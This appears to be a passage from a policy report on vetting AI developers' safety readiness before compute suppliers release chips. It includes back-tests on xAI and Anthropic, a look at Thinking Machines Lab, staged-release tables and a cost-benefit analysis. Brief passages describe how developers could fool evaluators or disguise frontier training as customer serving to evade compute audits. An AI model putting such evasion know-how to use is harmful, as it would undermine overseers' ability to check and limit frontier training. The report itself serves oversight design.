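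Companies also have less reason to redact evidence of their readiness. A rival could learn a lot from a description of Anthropic's training methods, but almost nothing from how long the person on duty took to pause a run. Security details are an exception because they could help an attacker. The company can show those privately to an evaluator, who tells the supplier or investor only whether the company has met each milestone and whether the evaluator saw everything needed to decide.

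METR's independence is in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, pointing out that METR has about 35 employees, that some have close friends at AI companies, that its free use of Anthropic's models has monetary value, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. SE Gyges considers the close ties the most serious problem and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement the least serious. But an evaluator who might lose access also has a reason to be gentle. METR disclosed much of this itself, including that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the assessment team, who declined it. Its ties to Anthropic also did not stop it from publicly disagreeing with the company's account of its July models.

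Gaming of assessments is a bigger worry at companies that cooperate less. When METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to deceive it. METR says it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, none of which was founded in the past three years. A new developer would be harder to assess because it would have fewer records to inspect and nobody whose job is to find them.

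In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Back-test: xAI in July 2025

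Suppose a cloud supplier had run the procedure on xAI in mid-July 2025, a week after Grok 4 came out, using only what was public by then.

The first two steps take minutes. Colossus had been running since 2024, so everything on the list was already due. The public evidence was poor:

- xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report.
- Its safety framework was still a draft. xAI had promised a final version by May and missed the date.
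- The day before the launch, Grok had praised Hitler on X. xAI switched off its text replies that day, which suggests that someone could act in an emergency, but the company later said that the fault had lasted about 16 hours.

Each item has an innocent explanation, and Google's late card shows that relying on one item alone would catch too many companies. Together, they justify hard questions. The supplier would have asked to see the Grok 4 tests and to meet the people who ran them. xAI would have struggled to show that all four essentials worked, given what is now known about its safety team of two or three people. So the procedure would probably have exposed xAI's general weakness before it led the company to break its own policy in August and to the image scandal that December, though it would not have predicted either event.

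Most of the evidence that now looks damning came too late to help. The Washington Post's account of the small team, Devin Kim's lawsuit and the SpaceX filing all date from 2026, and Stanford's score of 14 came out in December 2025. Before then, an outside judgement had to rest almost entirely on the comparison of dates.

July 2025 was also too late to assess xAI. Grok 3 and Grok 4 started training around September 2024, so a supplier should have run the procedure before then. At that point xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but neither it nor Meta had published a framework. A supplier using only public evidence could not have told a company with two safety staff from one with hundreds of security engineers. The verdict would have been "unproven", and the outcome would have depended on whether the supplier then asked xAI for more evidence.

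### Back-test: Anthropic in 2022

Anthropic would have failed the 2026 checklist in 2022. It had no safety framework, no model card for Claude, and little evidence of how secure it was or who could stop a training run. Its best evidence of restraint, the decision to hold back an early version of Claude, was not yet widely known.

The second step should prevent this mistake, because it asks what was due at the time. No developer had published a safety framework in 2022, so lacking one could not distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Anthropic's compute was small too. Its papers from that period describe a model with 52 billion parameters, trained on about 400 billion tokens:

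- 6 × (52 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 1/800 of 10^26. A model of that size could do little harm by today's standards, although it was not far behind the strongest models of its day.

There was also good evidence in Anthropic's favour. In August 2022 it published a study of nearly 39,000 attempts by hired testers to make its models say harmful things, and it released the data. Few companies had done anything similar, and the study showed that Anthropic had people who could run tests and write up unflattering results. The fair verdict in 2022 was that Anthropic had capable testers but was otherwise unproven. An investor would have had to ask about the rest, and nobody can now say how good the answers would have been. A judge who skipped the fourth step and treated silence as failure would have rejected Anthropic, which published the first safety framework a year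 later.

Judging two companies correctly is weak support for a procedure, since anyone designing one in 2026 knows how both companies turned out. Its rate of false alarms is also unknown, because no new laboratory has yet caused a catastrophe, so a judge cannot tell how many of the companies that fail the procedure would have gone on to do serious damage.

### Thinking Machines Lab before its gigawatt

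The answer is not yet known for Thinking Machines Lab. The company's own target for deploying the first Vera Rubin systems is early 2027, but its deadline could be weeks away, since the first 77 megawatts would be enough.

The public evidence on Thinking Machines Lab's testing is fairly good. Its announcement of each Inkling model links to a model card, including *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) in July. On November 5 the company launched a 594-billion-parameter successor, described in its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). It withheld the weights at launch and planned to release them the following week, once outside testers had finished. This staged release follows the policy the company set out in July, and xAI did nothing comparable when it was the same age.

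Customers could fine-tune the new model from the first day, so some could alter its behaviour before the outside testers had finished, although the company could still cut them off. The company also named the week of the open release in advance, which suggests confidence in the model but leaves little time to act on a bad result. An investor could ask what the testers would have had to find for the company to cancel the release.

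Several people who knew the company's systems have left, including the chief technology officer. A source close to the company told Axios that it was hiring more people from the top laboratories than it was losing to competitors. That is plausible for a company that quadrupled in a year, but replacements have to learn the systems from scratch.

Murati has argued that AI has too few structural checks, according to Dina (2026) in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*. An outsider can therefore ask which checks bind her. Her company does not appear to have said who can pause a run, who must approve a restart, or how it protects its weights.

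The company has shown that it has testers, but the other three essentials are unproven. That is reasonable while its largest known run is about a ninth of 10^26 FLOP, though it would be inadequate when its first Vera Rubin systems start training.

Two good times to ask a company for a night-time drill are when it is raising money and before its first chips are delivered. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that the company was discussing a round of at least $1 billion, which its existing investor Accel might lead. But $1 billion would buy only about 26 megawatts of computing power at Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia, which supplies the chips and owns a stake, has far more influence and could ask for the drill before the first delivery. The drill would take one night, and if the company failed or refused, Nvidia would have to decide how to respond.

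### After a poor result

A supplier, investor or official has four main choices, and each has a precedent of some kind, though mostly from other industries.

A supplier's simplest option is to refuse service. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting Parler, a social network, because of violent posts. Parler was back online about a month later with another host. Refusal works only if other suppliers also refuse or have no capacity to offer, which is more likely for a gigawatt of chips than for website hosting. CoreWeave's contract with Poolside ended over a missed deadline, not safety, but it shows that a developer can survive the loss of a frontier compute deal.

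Releasing compute in stages lets a developer keep working while it improves its readiness. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI step by step, as each gigawatt came into use. Those milestones concerned construction. The first reactor at Barakah is a better model for milestones based on safe operation. After it started in August 2020, operators raised its power gradually, testing as they went, and reached full power that December.

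For a new developer with a gigawatt on order, the stages might be:

| Stage | Power | Largest run allowed | Time such a run takes | To reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 MW | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 23 days | The person on duty pauses a run within an hour in a surprise drill; the minimum roster is full |
| 2 | 250 MW | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 46 days | Outside testers finish before wide internal use; the company repairs what a break-in team finds |
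| 3 | 1 GW | Set by the framework | – | – |

The limit on the size of a run is essential, because a developer can train a large model on little power by taking longer. To keep a 90-day run below 10^26 FLOP by limiting power alone, the supplier would have to release no more than about 26 megawatts.

Checking the size of a run requires records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every job on their chips, including its purpose and computing time, so that auditors can check how the company divides its compute. They think a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for their aim of verifying an industry-wide slowdown, but it may not be for checking a single site. Six per cent of a gigawatt is 60 megawatts, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in 39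 days. A supplier would also want to watch for thousands of connected chips working on one job for weeks.

A third choice is to require outside evaluators. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook required an independent assessor to gather facts and run tests, and not to rely mainly on what managers said. A compute contract could use almost the same wording. It should also stop the developer from ending the evaluators' access on its own, which would remove one of SE Gyges's objections to METR's arrangement. However, evaluators are scarce. Singer and colleagues list stronger arrangements for evaluating and assessing AI among the steps California still has to take after SB 53.

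Finally, a supplier can let the developer use the chips for anything except frontier training. The closest precedent is the Federal Reserve's treatment of Wells Fargo after the bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve let the bank keep serving customers but barred it from growing until it improved its governance. It lifted the limit in June 2025, more than seven years later. The bank survived and had a strong reason to improve, but a limit that long would outlast the useful life of AI chips.

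This choice suits a developer that earns revenue from serving customers. It is harder to enforce than it sounds because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time answering prompts, much as it does for customers, so a developer could describe training as serving customers. The contract therefore has to cover any job whose results are used to update the model's weights, and the auditors have to be able to see whether a job's results were used that way.

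### The cost of being wrong

Wrongly holding back a careful developer wastes money and may push it towards a supplier that doesn't vet its customers. Repeated mistakes like this would also protect the largest laboratories from competition. If a judge instead approves a careless developer, the decision puts people at risk who had no part in it.

We can roughly compare the two costs. Keeping 950 megawatts idle for three months, as the first stage above might, wastes about $1.8 billion, or $0.9 billion if the owner recovers half by renting out the chips. At the lower figure, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.9 percentage points. For a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage, California's threshold for a catastrophe, the delay would have to reduce the chance by 90 points, and nobody assessing the organisation could honestly claim that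 it would.

Cheaper measures are justified by much smaller reductions in risk. An 11-week assessment like METR's costs about $530,000, so it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the same $1 billion disaster by about 0.05 percentage points. A drill costs even less. A supplier with modest doubts should therefore ask for a drill and an outside assessment, and hold back most of the chips only if the developer fails them or if its models could do damage on a much larger scale.

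Releasing chips too late is also easier to correct than releasing them too early. The supplier can release the remaining chips the morning after a successful drill, but it cannot recover weights that a thief has copied.
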